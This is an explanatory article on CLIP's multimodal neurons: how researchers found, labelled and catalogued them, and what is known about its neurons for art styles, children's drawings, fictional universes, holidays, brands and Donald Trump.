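# Art-style, fictional-universe and children's-drawing neurons in CLIP

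## How CLIP's neurons were found, labelled and catalogued

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. The networks match images with their accompanying text. Each network consists of layers, and each layer holds hundreds or thousands of channels, which researchers call neurons or units. For any image, a neuron produces a number, its activation, that measures how strongly the neuron responds.

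Two months after CLIP's announcement, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing or an image of its written name. The researchers sorted a selection of neurons into families such as art styles, holidays, brands and fictional universes. People chose both the families and the label for each neuron, so the quality of the labels depends a good deal on how those people worked.

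### The training task

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from public internet sources. To get variety, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, plus the titles of its more searched-for articles, which presumably brought in many celebrities, companies and film franchises.

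Training runs in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce an image vector I_i for each picture and a text vector T_j for each caption, all scaled to length one. The dot product I_i · T_j, multiplied by a learned scale factor, gives a similarity score s_ij for every possible pairing, N² of them. Only N of those pairings are real. For image i the loss is

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

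which shrinks as the true caption's score rises above the scores of all the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the pictures, and the total loss averages the two. In the post that introduced the model, OpenAI's *CLIP*, the task appears as a very long multiple-choice question: given an image, pick its real text out of 32,768 random snippets.

CLIP learns to match images with captions from the internet, without a fixed list of categories, so it helps to represent anything that distinguishes one caption from another, including much more than objects. Goh and colleagues point out that a person captioning stadium photographs has to recognize the sport and may need to know the individual players. Similarly, a caption may depend on which holiday a table decoration is for or which film a costume comes from.

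Radford and colleagues trained eight main CLIP models. Three use a vision transformer as the image encoder, and five use a ResNet, a well-established design that passes small filters over the picture. Goh and colleagues studied the ResNet models and found multimodal neurons in every size they examined. They concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized model that uses about four times the compute of the basic ResNet-50. They chose it partly because they had trouble getting one of their main tools to work on the largest models, and did not know why.

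The neurons are in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, which has 2,560 of them in RN50x4. Only two steps follow before the image is compared with the caption. A pooling step merges the different positions in the picture into one vector, and a linear projection is then applied to it. These neurons are therefore the closest to language on the vision side, which makes them a natural place to look for something like a concept.

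### What "multimodal" means here

The word "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in human patients that responded to particular people. A famous one fired for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. Goh and colleagues use the word in the same sense, for a vision neuron that responds to one subject across photographs, drawings and images of words.

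A neuron in CLIP's image encoder "responds to text" when its activation rises for a picture with letters in it. CLIP also has a text encoder, but it plays no part in this response. Goh and colleagues grant that the match between the two encoders is another kind of multimodality, but they find it less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to produce it.

CLIP learned to read text in images, though this was not an explicit goal of its training. Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, first noticed the ability, which improved as the project went on. Radford and colleagues then measured it, with uneven results. They turned sentences from a standard sentiment test into images and fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output. The classifier reached 80.5% accuracy, about level with a word-vector baseline that had the actual text. On photographed house numbers, CLIP scored 51%. On handwritten digits,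 without any training examples, it scored 88.4%, worse than plain logistic regression on raw pixels. CLIP reads clean, digitally drawn words best, and Goh and colleagues used words in this form when they tested its neurons.

### Four ways to put a label on a neuron

Researchers discovered the neurons with the simplest tool, dataset examples. The researcher runs a large collection of images through the network, keeps those that activate a neuron most, and looks for what they have in common. Michael Petrov built this at scale for CLIP, and he and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron, the Spider-Man neuron, among the results. The method's weakness is that some things often appear together in images, which can make it unclear which of them a neuron responds to. If the top images all show pumpkins in the dark, the researcher can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to pumpkins,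 the colour orange or Halloween.

Feature visualization helps with that by producing a synthetic picture of what drives the neuron. The researcher uses the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to an image's pixels to find small changes that would raise the activation, makes them, and repeats the process. Goh and colleagues give an example from an older vision network, InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cars and cats' heads. Feature visualization produced a whole cat's head, including whiskers, as well as chrome and the corners of car bodies. The researchers concluded that the neuron responded to two unrelated things, rather than just to a resemblance between headlights and eyes.

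For the third tool, the researchers rendered English words as images, fed them to the vision side, and ranked them by activation. A yellow neuron responds to "yellow", and also to "banana" and "lemon". Because the output is a list of words, they could use it to estimate how many neurons represent places. In RN50x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had only geographic words in their top five. That count misses regional neurons with other words high on their lists, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron or "volkswagen" for a German one. So the researchers grouped neurons by how many of the five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was truly regional. This gave a total of about 4% on a conservative definition and as much as 8% on a liberal one.

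The fourth method searches for captions, and it does bring in the text encoder. Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for an image and a text as

x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img is the vector of activations in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the text vector, and W is a matrix that stands for everything between them. Fix a single neuron on the image side, and a hill-climbing search can look for the text that scores highest with it. The output is only half language. For the happy neuron one result contained "love a smile like this", followed by a nonsense hashtag-like word. The published strings were also cherry-picked, by the researchers' own account, from a set of 28.

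The caption search shows which captions a neuron pushes CLIP towards, whereas dataset examples, feature visualization and rendered words show what activates the neuron. The formula ignores where things are in the picture, a simplification its inventors call "somewhat extreme". They tested the approximation in one setting. They first used it in reverse to find which neurons contribute most to a phrase such as "I feel jealous". Then they took the top neuron for each emotion word shown, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for that word went up.

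The team studied three neurons (Donald Trump, mental illness, and a part of Africa) more carefully, because strong responses show only part of a neuron's behaviour. They divided each neuron's range of activation into equal steps, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation, and sampled images at each step. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. This gives the probability that an image at a given activation belongs to a given category. The method measures only precision. If a neuron fails to fire for many relevant images, the method doesn't reveal it, because those images are lost among the huge number with activations near zero. None of the three was an art-style, holiday, brand or fictional-universe neuron. The labels in those families are based on quicker methods, mostly on what excites the neuron. Bocini (2025) describes this reliance on activation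 selectivity as common in this kind of research.

### Drawing one facet at a time

Feature visualization works poorly on the neurons that made CLIP interesting. These neurons respond to several distinct kinds of image, called facets, such as a face, a logo and a word. Because the method optimizes a single image, it either mixes the facets into something nonsensical or shows one and omits the rest.

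Earlier researchers had tried starting the optimization from varied real images, or adding a term that rewards diversity. Goh and colleagues instead steer the picture towards a theme of their choosing. They collect images of the theme, faces for instance, and train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the network's lower layers to tell those images from ordinary ones. Then they maximize

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

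Here x is the image being generated. The function g is the lower part of the network, so g(x) is a vector of intermediate activations. The function f is the rest of the network, up to the neuron, so f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation, which ordinary feature visualization maximizes. The vector w holds the probe's weights, which are large for intermediate activations typical of the theme. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much a small increase in each intermediate activation would raise the neuron's activation. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and wᵀ( … ) sums the products, weighted by w.

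The second term therefore rewards intermediate features that are typical of the theme and also help to excite the neuron. A simpler version that added wᵀg(x), without the gradient, would reward anything face-like, whether or not it helped to excite the neuron. The researchers found that including the gradient gave far better pictures, and they believe it filters out irrelevant features.

The facets OpenAI lists are text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature, along with an unrestricted "any". Because the researcher picks the facet, a visualization from the face facet will tend to look like a face for almost any neuron. It can show what sort of face activates the neuron most, but dataset examples are needed to check whether the neuron responds to faces at all.

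### How many neurons make sense, and how the families came about

To estimate roughly how much of the layer they could understand, Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 neurons into three groups. They judged 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though each facet made sense separately. They did not yet understand the remaining three (6%).

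This small count is the closest the study comes to an unbiased one. The researchers graded their own readings, and the note that reports the figures gives no criterion for "interpretable". The 38 interpretable neurons are not necessarily multimodal, since a neuron could qualify by responding to something simple and visual.

The better-known figure of neuron families shows selected neurons from the last convolutional layers of four CLIP models, in sixteen groups that the researchers arranged by hand. They labelled each neuron after looking at hundreds of images that activate it, and illustrated the label with whichever visualization, regular or faceted, showed it best. One group, abstract concepts, contains neurons that fit in no other group.

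A family with many entries in the figure is not necessarily common in CLIP, and a single model may not contain every neuron shown. Which neurons form depends partly on chance. Every model the team examined had an Australia neuron, but some seemed to have no neuron for the United Kingdom and apparently grouped it with Europe. The lack of a neuron for a subject also doesn't mean that a model can't recognise it. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP could often identify a photo as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

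Later researchers have tried to label neurons without a human. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) first uses CLIP's own two encoders to score every image in a probe set against every word on a list. It then records the target neuron's average activation on each image and labels the neuron with the word whose scores track those activations most closely. The label can only be a word on the list, and the method is somewhat circular when the neuron is also from CLIP, because CLIP then supplies the scores used to label its own neuron.

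Automatic labels can also be too coarse for neurons like these. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) covers 512 neurons from the same layer of the smaller CLIP ResNet-50. An older tool, MILAN, had labelled 168 of them "text", while the newer method, which uses GPT-4V, could often name the specific word. The tools also disagree. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine labels, labels two neurons of a vision transformer "killer whale" and "Irish water spaniel", while *CLIP-Dissect* labels them "figs" and "checker". The hand-made labels of 2021, by contrast, were based on someone looking at hundreds of pictures.

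### Microscope

OpenAI had already built Microscope, an online catalogue of every significant layer and neuron in a handful of much-studied vision models (its introduction gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another). Each neuron had its own linkable page, which was meant to let anyone who doubted a claim such as "this unit detects cars" check it.

With the 2021 article, OpenAI published feature visualizations, dataset examples and text feature visualizations for every neuron in RN50x4. The text feature visualizations appear to be the output of the caption search. Neuron numbers in the literature refer to this catalogue. For example, the finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", is number 1330.

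It is unclear whether the catalogue still works. OpenAI's introduction to Microscope still linked to it in August 2026, and there is no known closure notice, but the linked pages may no longer load.

The undated *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a partial substitute. It offers up to 100 top images for each of 2,560 RN50x4 neurons, along with feature visualizations. The images come from ImageNet, a collection built around a thousand categories of object. That is adequate for a dog neuron, but if a neuron responds to a comic-book franchise or a style of painting, even its best match in ImageNet may be a poor guide to what it detects.

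The model is the more durable record. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4, so anyone can feed it images and recompute the activations. OpenAI also published code for some of the article's diagrams. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, still listed that code in April 2025, four years after it was last changed.

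## Neurons for art styles and children's drawings

CLIP's art-style neurons respond to how an image was made, whereas most of its other neuron families concern what an image shows. Goh and colleagues say they detect "different ways in which an image might be drawn, rendered, or photographed". The family is therefore broader than its name suggests, covering photographic technique and computer graphics as well as painting. A neuron can also belong to the family without matching any category an art historian would recognise.

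This family of neurons is not well documented. Goh and colleagues discussed region, person and emotion neurons in detail and invited readers to explore the others in Microscope. The neurons they found include one for anime, which presumably belongs to this family. OpenAI cites units 75, 587 and 122 as examples of neurons that respond to art styles, but doesn't name the styles. The anime neuron may be one of these three.

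OpenAI mentions unit 1640 alongside the style neurons and describes it as responding to images with evidence of digital alteration. It closely resembles a style neuron because it responds to what someone did to a picture rather than what the picture shows. It could also fit in the separate family for image features, which includes watermark detectors.

CLIP had a reason to learn such things, since captions often mention the medium ("watercolour", "black and white photo").

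### Telling a style neuron from a subject neuron

A style neuron should respond consistently to a style even when the subject changes. The reverse should hold for a subject neuron, such as the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to the character in both photographs and comics. The table below illustrates the difference using predictions for idealised neurons, not measurements.

| Picture | Neuron for the style of children's drawings | Neuron for houses | Neuron for Spider-Man |
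|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a house | low | high | low |
| Child's drawing of a house | high | high | low |
| Child's drawing of Spider-Man | high | low | high |
| The word "drawing" in plain type | depends (see below) | low | low |

The child's drawing of a house can't distinguish the style neuron from the house neuron by itself, because both respond to it. Comparing it with other images can. The photograph shows the same house in a different style, while the drawn Spider-Man keeps the style but changes the subject. Dataset examples alone might not be enough to tell the neurons apart, because children draw a lot of houses, so a neuron's top images could all be crayon houses whether it detects the style or the subject.

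The rendered word looks nothing like a child's drawing, so a neuron that detects only that look would not respond to it. If the activation rises anyway, and doesn't rise for a control word such as "photograph", the neuron responds to the idea of drawing as well as the look. It might then also respond to a photograph of a box of crayons. Goh and colleagues think of their neurons as something like topic features, which respond to a cluster of related things. Such an anime neuron could respond to the drawing style, the word "anime" and a photograph of a fan in costume, and the distinction between style and subject would be a matter of degree.

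Four pictures are too few to establish any of this for a real neuron. A proper test would use many subjects, each in many styles, and split the activation for style s and subject c into parts:

a(s, c) = m + p_s + q_c + r_sc

Here m is the average activation over all the pictures, p_s is what the style adds, q_c is what the subject adds, and r_sc is whatever depends on the particular combination of style and subject. For a style neuron, p_s should vary a lot between styles and q_c should vary little between subjects. A subject neuron should show the opposite. Large values of r_sc would mean that the neuron responds to specific combinations, for instance to anime faces but not to anime landscapes.

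Researchers already make picture sets like this for other purposes. *SCAdapter* (2025), a method for transferring style between images, starts from 5,000 photorealistic images and 5,000 paintings and generates versions with the same content in 15 styles, including anime, cubism, impressionism and sketch. It relies on the finding that averaging CLIP's vectors for the same content in different styles mostly removes the style. Subtracting the content part from the full vector leaves an estimate of the style. *SCAdapter* uses the whole output of a different CLIP model, but anyone could run a similar picture set through RN50x4 and record single neurons. They would have to choose the styles carefully, because *SCAdapter*'s 15 include winter, autumn and dusk, which many people would count as subject matter. There seems to be no published test of this kind on units 75, 587 and 122.

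### Children's drawings and the parental-status neuron

Goh and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to children's drawings, but they say it "seems related to parental status" and don't present it as a style neuron. It also responds to images of children, children's toys and words like "mom", "dad" and "parent". They describe it in a note about neurons close to protected characteristics such as age, religion and disability.

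It is unconfirmed whether CLIP also has a separate neuron for children's drawings. Neither the text of the 2021 article nor OpenAI's announcement describes one. The article's figure of neuron families and the Microscope catalogue could include one, since both show many neurons that the text doesn't discuss, but the parental-status neuron is not evidence for it.

A neuron might detect pictures that look as if a child drew them, or it might detect anything to do with parenthood. The first hypothesis is about appearance because CLIP's only information about who drew a picture comes from the picture itself. Both hypotheses predict a strong response to a crayon picture of a family.

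The style hypothesis doesn't seem to fully explain the parental-status neuron. A photograph of a toy isn't a drawing, and the word "dad" in plain type doesn't look childlike. Parenthood fits the list of things that excite the neuron much better, but childhood in general is a third candidate. Children, toys and crayon drawings all belong to childhood, and children use the words "mom" and "dad". The response to "parent" slightly favors parenthood. But the list doesn't show how strongly each item excites the neuron, which would matter here.

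Some pictures would separate the hypotheses better than others:

- A child's drawing of a truck, scanned so that no home or family is visible, should strongly activate a neuron for the style. A parenthood neuron might respond weakly by association.
- A photograph of a father pushing a pram, with no toys or drawings in view, should activate a parenthood neuron and not a style neuron. An accomplished pencil portrait of a mother and baby should do the same.
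- An adult's deliberately childish drawing of an office printer has the look without the associations. It would be a hard case for the parenthood hypothesis if it produced a strong response.
- A photograph of pupils in a classroom, with no parents around, would help to tell childhood from parenthood.

For *Pencils to Pixels*, Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson (2025) collected 1,338 drawings by children, adults and AI systems on a creative drawing task, and measured their style separately from their content. The study is about creativity, not neurons, but because all the drawings came from the same kind of task, a researcher could pair a child's drawing with an adult's drawing of similar content and check whether a CLIP neuron tells them apart.

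The distinction also matters for bias. Goh and colleagues warn that CLIP could show biased behaviour towards parents when a picture has a child's drawing in the background. Suppose a system uses CLIP to rank photographs of people at work, and one photograph shows a crayon drawing on the wall. If the drawing activates a neuron for parenthood, it may raise the photograph's scores for captions about mothers and fathers, and so change how the system ranks the person. A neuron for crayon marks would be more likely to raise the scores for captions about drawings, which seems less worrying. The researchers gave this as an example of a bias that people are less alert to than bias about race or gender. They reported no experiment on it, but a simple test would be to paste the same drawing into a set of office photographs and compare CLIP's scores with and without it.

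### The painting neuron's part in "creative"

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP's image encoder has emotion neurons. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP represents the remaining words by combining neurons, and that the combination for "creative" includes a painting neuron.

To find the neurons associated with each emotion word, the researchers used the approximate formula for CLIP's image–text score in reverse. With the text fixed, the product W x_text is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. They computed this list for prompts such as "i am feeling creative" and "a photo of me with a creative expression on my face", and for similar prompts with many other emotion words. They then fitted a sparse logistic regression, a classifier that uses few neurons, to find the ones that best distinguish each word's lists from the others. They removed by hand the neurons that respond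 to bigrams, because these are typographic features rather than emotional ones.

So when the painting neuron is active, CLIP should give a higher score to a caption about feeling creative. The team's blank-image check covered only the top neuron for each word, so it confirms the painting neuron's role only if that neuron was the top one for "creative".

It is also doubtful that this is a style neuron. Goh and colleagues present it as an example of physical objects helping to represent emotions, alongside a lightning neuron that forms part of "powerful". This suggests that it responds to paintings as objects in an image rather than to a painted look. An oil painting of a horse, for example, has the painted look but doesn't depict a painting. A separate "creative" neuron responds to art studios.

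### Style outside single neurons

CLIP may not store its information about style mainly in neurons that are easy to label. An influential earlier paper, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), represented style without such neurons, using the correlations between different types of neurons in an object-recognition network. These correlations capture which features tend to occur together, so no single neuron has to represent cubism. This was enough to re-render a photograph in the style of well-known artworks.

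*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) matches short phrases to attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers, which are components that pass information between parts of the picture. The first phrase for one head is "Artwork with pointillism technique", but the next phrases are about woven baskets, barcodes, houndstooth and quilted fabric. The head seems to pick up repeating patterns, including pointillism. Someone could similarly mislabel a neuron as a style neuron if they looked only at its responses to artworks.

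CLIP's output vector mixes style with content, which is a related problem for researchers who want to use it for style transfer. *SCFlow* (2025) trains a model to merge and separate the two without defining either. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) finds that *SCFlow*'s style vectors still contain traces of objects, for example in the style of sumi-e ink painting, and reports a cleaner separation.

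*StyleDecoupler* (2026) tries subtraction. It compares CLIP with DINO, a vision model whose training leads it to keep mostly content. In rough terms:

style information in CLIP ≈ (style and content information in CLIP) − (content information in DINO)

The method projects the content direction out of CLIP's vector. This relies on the strong assumption that DINO encodes very little style. According to the method's description, CLIP also captures only the kind of style that people can describe in words, as expected of a model trained on captions.

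In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine versions of CLIP, including RN50x4, recognise the style of 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. For each artwork, they compared CLIP's scores for prompts of the form "an artwork in [style] style". RN50x4 ranked the correct style first 34.4% of the time and in its top five 77.2% of the time. When matching each artwork with a short summary of its description, it ranked the correct summary first 74.1% of the time.

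The two numbers compare style with content imperfectly, because the summaries also mentioned style and period, and at least some named the painter. The effect of model size is better evidence. From the smallest ResNet to the largest, accuracy on the summaries rose from 66.3% to 82.8%, while accuracy on style fell from 35.4% to 34.3%. The best model of any kind, a vision transformer, reached 45.7% on style. Many of its errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. Asperti and colleagues also found misclassified artworks that CLIP had placed close to correctly classified ones with similar subjects. They conclude that CLIP prioritises objects and scenes over brushwork and palette.

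This is compatible with the neurons reported in 2021. A model can have a neuron for anime and still be unable to tell Baroque from Rococo, which is a much finer and partly historical distinction. The test also depends on how well the text encoder represents a style's name, so it could miss information in the image neurons.

Heatmaps, the usual way to show what CLIP responds to in a picture, don't help much with style, because a style is usually spread over the whole canvas. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods that highlight the regions most relevant to a prompt, using artworks and viewers with art-historical training. Even for objects and icons that have a location, such as saints and their attributes, the best method located the right region in 52% of cases on one collection and 29% on another, by a fairly lenient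 standard of overlap.

### Art historians and distributed concepts

The most thorough recent study, *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by dividing each image into a grid of 16 patches. It examines what two open vision–language models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, rely on when they name the style of an artwork. The dataset contains 5,000 paintings and other artworks in ten styles and 1,500 images of buildings in five styles.

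For each patch, they asked the model to name the style and recorded its internal vector at the moment it began to produce the name. They stacked the vectors into a matrix Z and looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it, by minimising

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with no negative entries in V

Each column of U is a "concept", and V gives how strongly each concept is active in each patch. The λ term pushes most of those activations towards zero, so that only a few concepts are active in each patch. Unlike a CLIP neuron, which is a single entry of the model's internal vector, a concept is a direction that can involve every entry.

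A simple classifier using only the concept activations could predict with up to 95% accuracy which style Qwen3 would name. To test whether the concepts had a causal effect, the researchers blurred the four patches of an artwork most associated with its style and measured how much the model's log-probability for the correct style fell. It fell more than when they blurred four random patches, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases.

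Six art historians on the research team then looked at 24 example patches for each of 128 concepts and judged 93 of the concepts (73%) to be reasonably coherent. In a second study, they saw 50 artworks, each with the model's prediction and a mixture of the model's top concepts and random ones, without knowing which were which. The paper's discussion says the top concepts were relevant to the style in 73% of cases, but the detailed results give 71%, since the historians rated 22 of 75 top concepts irrelevant to the predicted style. They rated more than 90% of the random concepts irrelevant. The historians agreed only moderately about which style an artwork belonged to, which limits how well any model could do by this measure.

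Because the study used other models and its concepts are distributed over many units, it can't confirm or refute a label on one of the 2021 neurons, such as unit 75. It does show how hard it is to separate style from subject. Most of the patch concepts seemed to be united by form, such as colour and texture, or by content, and relatively few by a particular style. One concept that looked specific to Rococo consisted mostly of details of women. The model also linked a concept made up of trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Romantic painters painted a lot of trees, so the link is useful for guessing the label, but a forest can appear in a painting of almost any style.

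## Neurons for fictional universes, holidays, brands and people

CLIP has neurons for Star Wars, Halloween, Nike and Donald Trump. Each of these subjects has a name that people put in captions and a set of recognisable things associated with it. These neurons are easier to check than style neurons, because a researcher can present the subject as a photograph, a drawing and a written name, and see whether the activation rises each time.

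### The Spider-Man neuron

The Spider-Man neuron, unit 244 of RN50x4, responds to photographs of the costumed hero, to comics and drawings of him, to spiders, and to the rendered word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with the Halle Berry neuron in the human brain and with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which detects people in general.

| | Halle Berry neuron (human) | Spider-Man neuron (CLIP) | Person detector (InceptionV1) |
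|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume; spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of her | Comics, drawings, spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

A drawn face has eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places, so the older neuron, unit 483, probably depends on something more photographic, such as skin texture or shading. The comparison favors CLIP a little, because unit 483 detects people in general and has no particular name to respond to. A network trained to identify individuals would be a fairer comparison. Goh and colleagues presume that face-recognition models have neurons for particular people too, but they think CLIP's are unusual because they also respond to names, symbols and associates.

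CLIP wasn't the first artificial network with a neuron like this. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) describes a network that took faces and names as inputs and merged them in a layer of 512 neurons. Neuron 326 responded to Halle Berry's face alone and to her name alone, but not to other people or other names. Of the 512 neurons, 306 responded to both kinds of input, against 27 in a comparison network. This network received text as a separate input, whereas CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels and had to learn to recognize text in them.

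Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported the original Halle Berry neuron in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The cell responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman, whom she had played in a film, but not to pictures of Catwoman without Berry. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is much less selective. It responds to Peter Parker (the hero's secret identity), to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics, and even to real spiders.

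### Fictional universes

A neuron that responds to the villains as well as the hero is close to a fictional-universe neuron, which Goh and colleagues define as one for "characters and concepts from within particular fictional universes". Examples include neurons for Star Wars, Pokémon and Marvel, and there is also one for the video game Minecraft. If the definition is right, the Star Wars neuron should respond to a lightsaber lying on a table as well as to Darth Vader. The article gives no breakdown of what excites each of these neurons.

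The researchers didn't find a neuron in CLIP for the actress Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series "Friends" that fires for her. One of the best-known human neurons also responds to Aniston. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found it in a patient's hippocampus, where it responded to all seven photographs of her alone, and not at all, or only very weakly, to photographs of other people. It didn't respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Three of the team recount in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that they tried many more pictures related to her the next day, and the cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, another star of "Friends". If they had started with pictures from the series, they might have called it a "Friends" neuron.

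Goh and colleagues compare their Star Wars neuron with a human neuron from *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). The human neuron, recorded in a patient, responded to pictures of Luke Skywalker and to his name, both written on a screen and spoken by a synthetic voice. It also responded to Yoda.

That session included only one picture of Yoda, so it is weak evidence for a Star Wars cell rather than a Luke Skywalker cell that also responds to one associated character. A cell for Jedi knights would have responded the same way. CLIP doesn't process audio, so its neuron can't respond to a spoken name, but it is far easier to test. Anyone with the released weights can show it thousands of stills from the films, while a recording session with a patient lasts about half an hour. Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention a unit from earlier recordings that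 responded only to cartoons from "The Simpsons". That unit may be a better human counterpart to this family of neurons.

### Holidays and brands

Holiday neurons respond to a holiday's name, decorations and customs. The labels in this family include Halloween, Hanukkah and birthday. Birthdays have a similar set of associations, such as cake, candles, banners and greetings, though they aren't calendar holidays.

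Holidays are a good test of abstraction because the things associated with each one look so different. A spinning top and the word "Hanukkah" have no shape in common. However, holiday objects tend to appear together in photographs, and they are also associated with other subjects. CLIP has a separate family of religion neurons, so a strong response to a nine-branched Hanukkah lamp could come from a neuron for the holiday or from one for Judaism. Testing the neuron with a seven-branched menorah, a general Jewish symbol, would help to tell them apart. Similarly, a response to a Halloween image could come from a neuron for autumn, since CLIP also has neurons for seasons and months. At least one neuron responds to both Christmas and an unrelated word, so a holiday label may be incomplete.

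Goh and colleagues describe brand neurons as the counterpart of person neurons, recognising a brand's identity instead of a person's. The family includes neurons for Nike, NASA and Spotify, and one labelled "big tech" that apparently covers several companies. NASA is a government agency, so "brand" here means something like an organisation with a logo.

The usual test, which compares a neuron's responses to a picture and to a written name, is weaker for brands because many logos contain the name. A neuron could respond to the NASA badge just because of the letters in it. Nike is a better case because its swoosh often appears without text. A neuron that responds to both a bare swoosh and "Nike" in plain type connects two things that look nothing alike. A running shoe with the logo removed would be a harder test, and would show whether the neuron detects the brand or a wider topic such as sportswear.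 There seem to be no published results of this kind for the brand neurons.

### The Trump neuron

The Donald Trump neuron is the only one in these four families that Goh and colleagues studied closely. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They think chance partly determines which people get a neuron, but that people are more likely to get one if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers think data collected in 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

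The neuron responds strongly to Trump in many settings, including effigies and caricatures, and to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. To find out what weaker activations mean, researchers blindly sorted about 650 images into categories and plotted each category's share at each level of activation (a conditional-probability plot). Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump.

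Neuron activations can reach thirty standard deviations because their distribution has much thicker tails than that of something like human height, where values that extreme never occur. Most images produce activations near zero, and the number of images falls roughly exponentially as the activation rises, so the team had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme parts of the plot. The team deliberately took as many images from the rare high levels as from the common low ones, so the 650 images are very different from a typical sample.

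Nick Cammarata, a team member, created the plots for this neuron and two others and labelled more than 1,500 images for them. He couldn't see the activations while labelling, so he couldn't adjust the labels to fit them. He still had to make some judgements about where a category ends, and the article reports no check by a second labeller.

The sorting suggested that the neuron responds more strongly to some people than to others, so the team tested this. For Trump and ten other public figures, including Mike Pence, Ted Cruz, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela, they searched Google Images for the person "giving a speech at a microphone". They kept only clear photographs of the person's face and took the median activation for each person. Without a shared setting, a neuron for Trump would be hard to distinguish from a neuron for politicians at podiums. Close associates such as Pence and Steve Bannon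 activated the neuron, though more weakly than Trump did.

Other subjects pushed the activation below zero. Those with the most negative activations included the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top images for each without looking at the activations. These images reliably produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags or photographs of King, had a stronger effect than general ones, such as a group of teenagers with raised fists.

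The team measured the negative numbers before a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The numbers therefore describe the evidence that reaches the neuron, and a rainbow flag counts as evidence against Trump. But the neuron outputs zero for the flag, as it would for a picture unrelated to him.

### Why the plot can't show what the neuron misses

The 90% figure measures precision. Recall, the probability that the activation is high given that the image is related to Trump, can be low even when precision is high.

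Suppose that a collection of a million images includes 1,000 of Trump, and that a neuron fires above 30 standard deviations for 200 of those and for 10 other images. Its precision at that level is 200 out of 210, or 95%. The remaining 800 images of Trump are near zero, along with almost all of the 999,000 other images, and make up about 0.08% of the images there. If someone labels 50 of the images near zero, the expected number of Trump pictures among them is 0.04. Although the neuron missed four out of five images of Trump, the plot would almost certainly show none of them near zero.

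The test with speeches avoids this problem because it starts from the person and measures the activation. It gives some idea of recall, but only for clear photographs of a face at a microphone. The neuron might not activate at all for Trump seen from behind or in a small, blurry picture.

The plots are still much better than looking only at the top images, which may not show what a neuron responds to most of the time. For a neuron for part of Africa, the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while the much more common medium activations mostly had to do with ethnicity. Any of the holiday, brand and fictional-universe neurons could also respond to different things at strong and medium activations.

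### One peak and its associates

Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. A Barack Obama neuron, for example, also fires for Michelle Obama, but more weakly. A Hitler neuron responds to his face and to Nazi symbols, but also to loosely related things such as German food. Many other neurons follow the same pattern, such as a morning neuron that fires more weakly for pictures of breakfast.

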